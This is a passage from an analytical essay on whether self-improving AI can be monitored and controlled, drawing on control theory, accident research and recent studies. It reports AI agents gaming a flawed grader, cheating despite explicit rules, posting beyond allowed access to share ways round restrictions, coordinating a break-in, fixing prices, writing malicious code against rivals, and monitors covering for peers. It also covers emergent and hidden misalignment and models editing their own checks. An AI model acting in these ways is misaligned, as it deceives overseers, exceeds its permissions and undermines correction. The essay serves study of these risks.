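3. The parts affect their surroundings, and some of these effects help the parts that caused them to last longer or spread.
4. Such parts become more common over time, whatever the machinery's goals are.
5. A control loop can sense, model and correct only a tiny share of the machinery's effects, while selection works through all of them. No control loop can therefore contain selection.
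6. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making chips takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and machines don't need air to breathe.
7. So selection will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts named after the theory, adds that the only way to be safe from such machinery is not to build it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the argument without taking a side, though its author became less sceptical after understanding it better.

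Natural selection doesn't require a motive. Dinosaurs evolved feathers without wanting them, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting more chip factories. Ellen also argues that intelligence is no protection, and gives the example of rats infected with *Toxoplasma*. A rat is far more capable than this single-celled parasite, but the parasite makes it lose its fear of the smell of cats, and then infects the cat that eats it.

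But people, unlike rats, know what parasites are, and have used such knowledge to wipe out smallpox. Critics of the argument have concentrated on this difference. In a long exchange with Ellen, one critic accepted that the pressure was real but saw no reason why it must defeat every opposing force. A capable AI with good goals could watch for parts that spread at people's expense and remove them. It could build many independent safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. It could also have a lasting taboo against damaging the biosphere, much as most Hindus have refused to eat beef for centuries.

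Ellen replied that a few thousand years of religious custom is short by evolutionary standards, and that the restraint would have to be almost universal, since a small group of machines that ignored it could keep growing. Redundant safeguards work for aircraft software because engineers know what they have to protect, but machinery that keeps learning would come to work in ways its safeguards were not designed for. Another critic thought that an aligned AI could take over keeping its successors aligned, and would do it better than people. Ellen answered that anyone who relies on this has to show why it would work. That is fair, but Landry and Ellen claim that it can't work, so they have to prove that.

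The fifth step of Landry and Ellen's argument is the weakest. A controller has to detect only the changes that matter, early enough to reverse them. It doesn't need to follow all of its own effects, which no controller can do, not even a thermostat. If machines were slowly removing oxygen from the air, a few cheap sensors would detect the loss, whichever of a billion effects was responsible. Landry and Ellen would need to show that some lethal change must escape detection, or that nobody could reverse it. Comparing the number of effects with the controller's capacity doesn't show either.

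The fourth step depends on how the parts reproduce. Selection requires differences that pass from one generation to the next. If factories build every part from one master design, wear in an old part doesn't pass to its replacement. Software can also verify copies. With a 256-bit checksum, a random copying error has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of going unnoticed. Learning is a better source of lasting differences because it is meant to change the system. So selection would probably be strong among many rival machines that copy what they learn, and weak in a system where one planner decides what gets built.

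*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* criticises a related habit among writers on AI, who imagine an opponent that can adapt without limit to any finite safeguard. It follows from that assumption that nothing can stop the opponent. Landry and Ellen assume that selection, rather than an opponent, has unlimited reach, and that the controller's reach is very limited. Landry has worked with the philosopher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model that could make the comparison between selection and the controller exact. One sceptic expects the model to produce a correct theorem that reveals little about real AI because its premises are too strong.

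People still run the mines, power stations and chip factories, so the first step of the argument does not hold today. But a weaker version already applies. AI companies keep and copy the models that score well on tests and please customers, so any behaviour that helps a model do either will tend to spread, even if nobody intended or noticed it. People control this selection for now because they choose the tests, and they would lose some of that control if they let AI systems choose tests too.

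### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

People already run systems they can't fully predict. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some of these systems are bound to have occasional serious accidents, however careful their operators are. He called these *normal accidents*. They occur in systems whose interactions are complex, so failures combine in ways nobody expected, and whose parts are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next, with no slack to stop it.

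| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post office | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power station |

A university often behaves unexpectedly, but a problem in one department rarely closes the others. A dam can fail quickly, but engineers understand fairly well how. Perrow worried about the bottom right-hand corner, which holds systems that both behave unexpectedly and fail quickly. In 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted. In feedback terms, the sensor measured the wrong thing, so the correction made the error worse.

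Extra safety equipment doesn't always help, because it adds parts that can interact. In 1966, a metal plate added for safety at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also thought such systems were hard to manage, because complex interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and no organisation could fully have both.

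In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which seemed to control systems without predicting them. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land within about a minute of one another on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The crews follow strict procedures in quiet periods, but when trouble starts, authority passes to whoever knows most about it, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. They train constantly and report their own mistakes.

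The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety record of American nuclear weapons, and in 1993 he sided mostly with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Perrow's supporters can cite this chain of failures, though the officer's intervention gives the Berkeley researchers' supporters something to cite as well.

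Neither theory is easy to test. If a dangerous system has had no disaster, Perrow can reply that not enough time has passed. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, and those records may partly reflect luck. Air travel is probably the best evidence that careful correction can work. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems, but the statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleagues estimate that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. However, airlines had decades of flights to learn from, and nearly every accident was confined to one aircraft.

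### Stopping a market for five seconds

Financial markets are very hard to predict because traders try to outguess one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US investment firm started an automated sale of futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Buyers withdrew, and fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

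The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and some sold for a penny. US regulators found that more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of shortly before. The exchanges cancelled these trades. Within weeks the regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved by 10% within five minutes, and they later tightened the rules for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. A 7% fall halted trading four times in March 2020.

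The five-second pause didn't require anyone to predict the crash. The exchange's computers monitored prices for signs of a runaway fall and responded on the same time scale as the fall. The exchange needed very little variety because the pause was the same whatever the cause. The pause also did little damage, since futures trading can wait five seconds. The price might have recovered anyway, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

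Other halts have worked less well. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Many of the funds held shares, and traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares weren't trading. On 4 January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts for when prices fell by 5% and 7%. Both halts occurred that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Traders seem to have anticipated the next halt and rushed to sell before it could trap them, which the regulators had not allowed for. The regulators dropped the rule that evening.

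### What would carry over to self-improving AI

AI developers have some advantages over operators of aircraft and reactors. A company can pause a training run and resume it later from a saved copy, which nobody can do with a plane in mid-air. It can record everything its agents write and every tool they use. If a new version turns out badly, it can go back to the old one, much as the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. Going back works only while the effects remain inside the company. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has read, or a copy of the model that someone has stolen. Stopping the system also becomes more disruptive once hospitals and banks depend on it.

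Finding the right thing to measure is much harder for AI than it was for the exchanges, which wanted to prevent wild prices and could measure prices directly. Companies can't directly measure whether an AI is trustworthy, so they have to rely on test scores and samples of behaviour. These are indirect evidence, like the light at Three Mile Island, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. Correcting an AI also has less certain effects than pausing trading, because retraining can unintentionally change other behaviour.

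The largest difference between self-improving AI and an airline or aircraft carrier is that the AI can alter its own controller. If a heating system could adjust its thermometer, it could make a room at 15°C read as 20°C, and the control loop would seem to be working perfectly. An AI that writes the code for its monitors, or trains the model that grades its successor, could do the same, by accident or on purpose. Airline and carrier crews also practise for months or years on equipment that stays largely the same, whereas people who oversee self-improving AI may have to learn about a new system every few weeks.

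In Perrow's terms, self-improving AI would certainly have complex interactions, but its builders partly control how tightly coupled it is. They can wait between versions, keep the old version running, and put the monitors and saved copies where no agent can change them. These precautions take time or money, and a company racing a competitor will be tempted to skip them.

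## Emergent behaviour seen in AI models and groups of agents

The argument that nobody can control self-improving AI assumes that new versions will behave in ways that are unpredictable in principle. AI models have surprised their builders, but a surprise doesn't show that the behaviour was impossible to predict. Sometimes people haven't looked for a behaviour or don't have a good method for predicting it, and sometimes they predict it and do nothing to prevent it.

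### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. Their average prediction error, called the *loss*, falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power, but scores on particular tasks can improve much less smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, the sharp rise came at 68 billion parameters.

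Experts have also misjudged why a model failed. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later managed the task at 540 billion parameters.

A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes $L$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent. If it earns credit only when every step is right, its chance of success is $p^L$. For ten steps this gives:

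| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model that gets half its steps right will probably score zero on a test of 100 such problems, even though it has learned a good deal.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They admit that a model's mistakes aren't really independent, but the formula still matched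 the general pattern.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring could hide gradual progress, though they doubted that it explained everything. Later evidence supports their doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave to the right answer, a measure that can rise gradually. Performance still began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

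A jump in a model's score may matter even when the scoring method explains it. If breaking into a hospital's network takes ten steps, an attacker must get all ten right. Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 99% would raise the chance of breaking in from 11% to 90%. But examiners who scored each step separately could predict the jump, as long as they knew what the steps were.

Chance can also produce jumps. Developers start training a model from random parameters, so two training runs can differ even if everything else is the same. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition from different random starts. Their results fell into separate clusters, even on a score without a threshold. Before such a run, developers can at most estimate the odds of each outcome. This is the closest that research on abilities has come to unpredictability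 in principle, since training the model may be the only way to find out what a particular start will produce.

### Forecasting abilities

Even this kind of luck may be detectable partway through training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starts. They learned to continue a pattern from earlier in a text, but at different times. Before a model could do this, it developed a component that attends to the previous token. The timing of this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned the skill, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. In an artificial language that Howe designed to fool this method, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the models could not learn the skill. A stricter rule gave none. The method works only if someone already knows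 which ability to look for and what comes before it, and nobody has shown that it works on the largest models.

Companies extrapolate from small models to predict what a large one will be able to do before they pay to train it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable trend in only 18 of them. On other tasks, the larger models did worse, or the scores went up and down, showed no trend or suddenly jumped. Even a small choice, such as which set of texts was used to measure the loss, could reverse which of two training sets looked better.

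The three researchers thought better methods might solve this, and they have since helped to develop one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. The network had an average error of 1.99%, against 3.56% for the usual kind of curve, and also worked on types of model and task it had not seen before. That is good enough for planning a budget but less reassuring for safety, because a forecast that was 60 points too low on one dangerous task and exactly right on the other 65 would have an average error of less than 1%.

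A model's abilities also depend only partly on its size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computing power can differ widely because of what developers do to them afterwards. Users can also cause jumps in ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers when told to work step by step. It adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

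Most of the famous jumps therefore seem to have been predictable, although they weren't predicted. Forecasters are getting better at predicting scores on existing tests, but they can't yet forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. This gap matters more for self-improving AI, because a model might acquire a skill in one cycle and use it to build its successor before anyone has written a test for that skill.

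### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour well beyond that task. They *fine-tuned* several models (trained them a little further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the developers want. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open Chinese coding model, and that training on secure code didn't cause it.

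*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how most of the broad misalignment disappeared in the most revealing test, which presented the same faulty code as material for a security course. Since the code was unchanged, the models must have responded to the apparent intention behind it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) called the result surprising and showed that it wasn't limited to code. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each time it became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because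 people who check training data are more likely to miss subtle mistakes.

In an experiment closer to real training, the team found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. This could be a more serious problem than broad malice in an AI that helps build its successor, because openly malicious behaviour, such as suggesting a bank robbery, is easy to spot.

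*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, gave misaligned answers to questions outside those fields. It collected eight answers to each of 168 questions, and the shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Most answers were still acceptable, so a quick check of a few could easily have found nothing wrong. The rate also depends heavily on the questions, which makes studies hard to compare.

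The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a villain more prominent because such advice fits a villain better than a competent assistant. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a similar set of patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

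This explanation is probably incomplete. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns to web pages about villains and domination. But fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the model's whole system of characters also breaks down. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) mentions another account, that it is easier to train a model to be generally bad than to be bad in only one way.

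Researchers did not predict emergent misalignment in 2025, but they have since found that some of it can in principle be predicted. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on a set of questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and from this could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. However, researchers worked out what to measure only after they had discovered the problem, and nobody knows whether the same measurements would predict a different kind of failure.

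### Removing misalignment or hiding it

Emergent misalignment also seemed easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 200 examples, they found no remaining misalignment in their tests, which looks like a success for feedback control.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing harmless data with bad data, or training on harmless data afterwards, can hide a model's misalignment instead of removing it. The models behaved well on ordinary tests but badly when a question contained cues from the original training. For example, a model trained on insecure code might seem aligned until it was given a question that looked like a coding task. Other remedies reduced the problem without eliminating it.

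Blocking the responsible patterns during training seems to work better than repairing a model later, but developers have to know beforehand which patterns to block. If they find the problem only after fine-tuning, restoring a copy saved before it may be better than trusting a repair.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the examples used to teach it. In May 2026 *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits. In December Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character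 often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training against one problem can cause another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude, after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents, began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out. Nobody seems to have predicted the side effect, but a test revealed it and the company corrected it. Feedback is supposed to work this way, but here it depended on a simulation in which Claude could misbehave.

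All these results make it harder to use one model's test score as evidence about how its successor will behave. Developers can't assume that bad behaviour learned in training will be limited to similar tasks, or that good behaviour will carry over to new ones. They have to test models on tasks very different from the training examples, and test them again after each fix.

### A hundred agents at a mathematics conference

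Companies increasingly use AI agents in groups, and a group can behave in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. In 2026 Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference with 100 agents, all based on its model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to prove 71 statements, from simple exercises to unsolved problems. Clark (2026) summarises the resulting paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in *Import AI 472*.

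A program graded the proofs and put every accepted one in a library that all the agents could read. The agents could also use a public noticeboard and send one another private messages. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit for it. The first agent to solve a problem received the credit, and the problem then closed to everyone else.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program that gave it credit for invalid proofs. The library passed these proofs on to the other agents as if they were good examples, and within 27 minutes the group had received credit for the remaining 34 problems. To anyone tracking only the number of solved problems, the pace of research would have seemed to almost double.

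Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine did so readily, and five refused at first but joined in later. One agent reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without any penalty. Honest work also earned no credit if a cheating agent finished first. Another 62 agents never noticed, and kept looking for real proofs until there were no problems left.

The other 24 objected. Some warned their peers, one stopped work in protest, and several sent the organisers bug reports with suggested fixes. But nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to challenge a false proof or remove it from the library.

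The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating, and that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. They therefore had not predicted the details of this outbreak. But they had foreseen cheating clearly enough to forbid it, and people can expect a recurring result to happen again. The only thing the researchers had built to stop the cheating was the grading program, which contained the flaw.

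In this episode, the feedback system detected the problem, but no one was there to act on it. Twenty-seven minutes is not long, but a person on duty could have read one complaint and paused the run. An automatic pause, like the five-second halt in the futures market, could have been faster. The researchers argue that cheats tend to stay ahead of efforts to repair each flaw in a grading program, so they also want agents to have ways to settle disputes and penalise offenders. Such powers could be useful, but they could also help the cheats in a group where cheats outnumber objectors.

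### Agents that make the same mistake

A heating engineer can ignore individual air molecules because their differences average out, but copies of one AI model differ much less and can make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents starting work on a computer game chose exactly the same name for their separate versions of the code. In another experiment, agents competing for a shared computer each sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

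Similarity between agents makes each one more predictable but the group more fragile. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, all three will miss about one fault in a thousand. If they are copies that miss the same faults, they will miss one in ten. A company that replaces a varied group of human reviewers with many copies of one model may therefore gain less safety than it would expect from the number of reviewers.

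Groups of agents can also do worse than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information the others lacked. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The researchers could not have found this weakness by testing agents one at a time, but they could measure it by testing groups.

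Economists or managers might have guessed the results of some of the other experiments. Agents selling identical goods began to fix prices almost immediately when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. In another test, three agents each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They locked one another out and wrote malicious programs to protect their own work. Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of these conflicts with a truce, while most conflicts between two older models ended by force or not at all. The conflict itself was no surprise, because Anthropic had based the test on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

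### Warnings that came true

Similar behaviour has occurred outside experiments. Clark describes OpenAI agents whose task let them look things up online but not post. They managed to post on an obscure German wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found about 18,000 posts. In another case, OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside team needed six days to reconstruct how the group had formed and spread, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

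Anderson says that all of this was anticipated. Researchers had warned in 2025 that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent had. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for the tests that led to the break-in. It once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents set it up again. Because these failures were foreseen, they are better evidence that people don't always act on predictions than that complex systems can't be predicted.

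Anderson argues more broadly that safety often doesn't carry over from single agents to groups. In 2025 hackers used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. A monitor that looked at one task at a time was unlikely to see the whole plan. Testing each module separately works well for some machines, but it can miss this kind of danger completely. Examiners also have to test the whole group and watch what passes between its members. Anderson notes that companies' published safety tests rarely include this.

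AI monitors may not be independent of the agents they watch. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a study led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, who warned that a monitor might fail to report another model's mistakes because it is protecting that model. Critics replied that the experiment's design may explain the result. Either way, a monitor built on a different company's model would be less likely to share the agents' blind spots, though it could still share some if both models were trained on much the same text.

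## What experiments show when AI systems revise themselves repeatedly

Most of the failures described so far appeared after one round of training or in a single run. When a system revises itself repeatedly, small faults could build up, or later revisions could repair them. Researchers have now run self-improvement loops for dozens of rounds, and sometimes for more than a hundred. Different loops revise an agent's code and tools, its memory, its training data or the weights (parameters) of the model inside it. Code is the easiest to study because a person can read every change.

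### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes anything, but this one relies on tests. The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then had five steps:

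1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model reads the record of the parent's attempts at test problems and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents get another 140.
5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

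The program chooses parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and neglected agents. If an agent solves a share $s$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice the weight of an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children.

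After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The first agent had solved 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model never changed, so the whole gain came from the code around it. Changes to that code included a tool for replacing a single phrase in a file and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and picking the best.

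Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents, the best score was 39.0%. When the system kept only its latest version, with no archive of earlier ones, the best score was 23.0%. The archive therefore seems to have mattered even more than the self-improvement. Two of the winning agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that always built on its latest version could easily have got stuck at either. About half of all new agents could no longer edit code.

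The improvements also helped when the agents ran on some other models. After a switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the gain with the same model was only about one point, from 35.6% to 36.8%, so some of the changes may have suited one particular model. In a side experiment with a different goal, scores sometimes rose even though what they were supposed to measure had not improved.

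### Later agents that rewrite code

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research. It runs each new agent on research tasks with a fixed budget and keeps a rewrite only if it does better on data the agent has never seen. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites, including one on weather forecasting.

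This result is impressive, but the main run wasn't fully recursive, because the engineers' agent did all the rewriting instead of the agents it improved. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether an improved agent would be better at the job. An agent from the middle of the run and the engineers' agent each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting code. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. Both averages are very close to the main run's final grade of 0.778, so perhaps rewriting the code around this particular model could bring little further improvement.

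Testing every variant takes a long time, so *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, ELITE, that skips this testing. ELITE makes several independent changes to the same parent agent, reads the resulting code and combines the parts that seem to fit together. Simple checks establish only that the new agent runs. On 60 tasks from a harder version of SWE-bench, the score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the same tasks and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, both fewer than two tasks ahead, but ELITE finished 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the simple checks, and they still needed an ordinary test at the end to find out whether the method had worked.

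### Keeping notes, and the cost of checking

An agent can also improve by keeping notes on its failures. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a simple loop of this kind. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from its failed attempts and rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens for use in later tasks. The loop does not check whether the new note is better than the old one.

The experiment compared this note-keeping agent with one that never changed and with more elaborate self-improving systems, using two models and two series of tasks. On average, the note-keeping agent solved 4.7 percentage points more of the tasks than the unchanging agent and used 3.6% more tokens. In every setting it matched or beat three systems that rewrite code or skills (Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI), and it used about two-thirds fewer tokens than they did.

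The three elaborate systems used most of their self-improvement tokens for verification, which means rerunning the agent on finished tasks to compare versions. Verification took 74.8% of these tokens for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. Improvement also used more tokens than the actual work in every setting, so verification alone made up roughly 50–60% of all the tokens these systems used. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

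The comparison is somewhat unfair to the expensive methods, because the two series had only 105 and 89 tasks. A company with millions of users could spread the cost of a good revision over far more work. But anyone who wants cheaper self-improvement will look for savings in verification first, and these checks covered only whether the agent solved its tasks; safety checks would cost extra. The note is also easier to oversee, since a person could read all 2,048 tokens in less than ten minutes.

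### Training data and weights

In a training-data loop, a model helps produce the examples from which it or its successor learns. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of collecting or generating data, selecting the best, training on it and evaluating the result. For example, a model might write 20 solutions to each of a thousand mathematics problems, train on the ones with correct answers and move on to harder problems. Chen and colleagues found, in the papers they surveyed, that the gains depend on how reliable the check is. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's assessment of its own work is the least.

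These loops can also lose variety. If 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method and the next model trains on 100 solutions picked at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses that method. The next model may then never learn it, and later models won't either unless new data bring it back. This can happen even when every solution in the training set is correct.

Changing a model's weights normally requires training, but Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let models edit theirs directly. A model with 27 billion parameters received its graded answers to practice problems. It could read and replace its weights and run itself a limited number of times. Some of its failures came from getting stuck, and in one answer it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. One of its tools could weaken whatever a weight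 matrix $W$ contributes along a chosen direction $u$ in the model's internal activity:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction to remove. The model then compared its edited and unedited selves on the same problems and decided whether to submit the edit. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, mistakenly describes this as eight consecutive rounds of improvement. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions, and every session started again from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The experiment shows only that a model can improve its weights once. Smaller models did worse. One with 9 billion parameters tested its edit and submitted it anyway, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero.

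### Losses without an attacker

Repeated revision can make an agent worse even if every accepted change raises its score. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four earlier methods that rewrite an agent's code and judge every version on the same set of tasks. All four methods improved the agent's performance on those tasks. On unfamiliar office tasks, most of the gain disappeared, and several of the methods produced agents that performed worse than the original.

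Chance can account for part of a measured improvement. Suppose 20 new variants are all exactly as good as their parent, and random error typically moves a score by 3 points. The highest-scoring variant will, on average, seem about 5.6 points better than it is. A system that keeps the highest scorer each time collects lucky variants, along with tricks that work only on the test.

Regularized recursive self-improvement (RRSI) limits how many changes a variant of an agent can combine, rejects changes aimed at particular test tasks, and removes parts that no longer help. It also reruns the unchanged agent several times to measure how much scores vary by chance. RRSI gained 6.0 points on the tasks it practised on and 1.8 on a set of software bugs it had never seen, and it didn't fall below the original agent on any of the held-out tests. In one of the four settings in *The RSI Tax*, however, RRSI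 solved 61.8% of the tasks, while an agent that didn't revise itself solved 66.3%. The gap is four tasks out of 89, so it could be due to chance.

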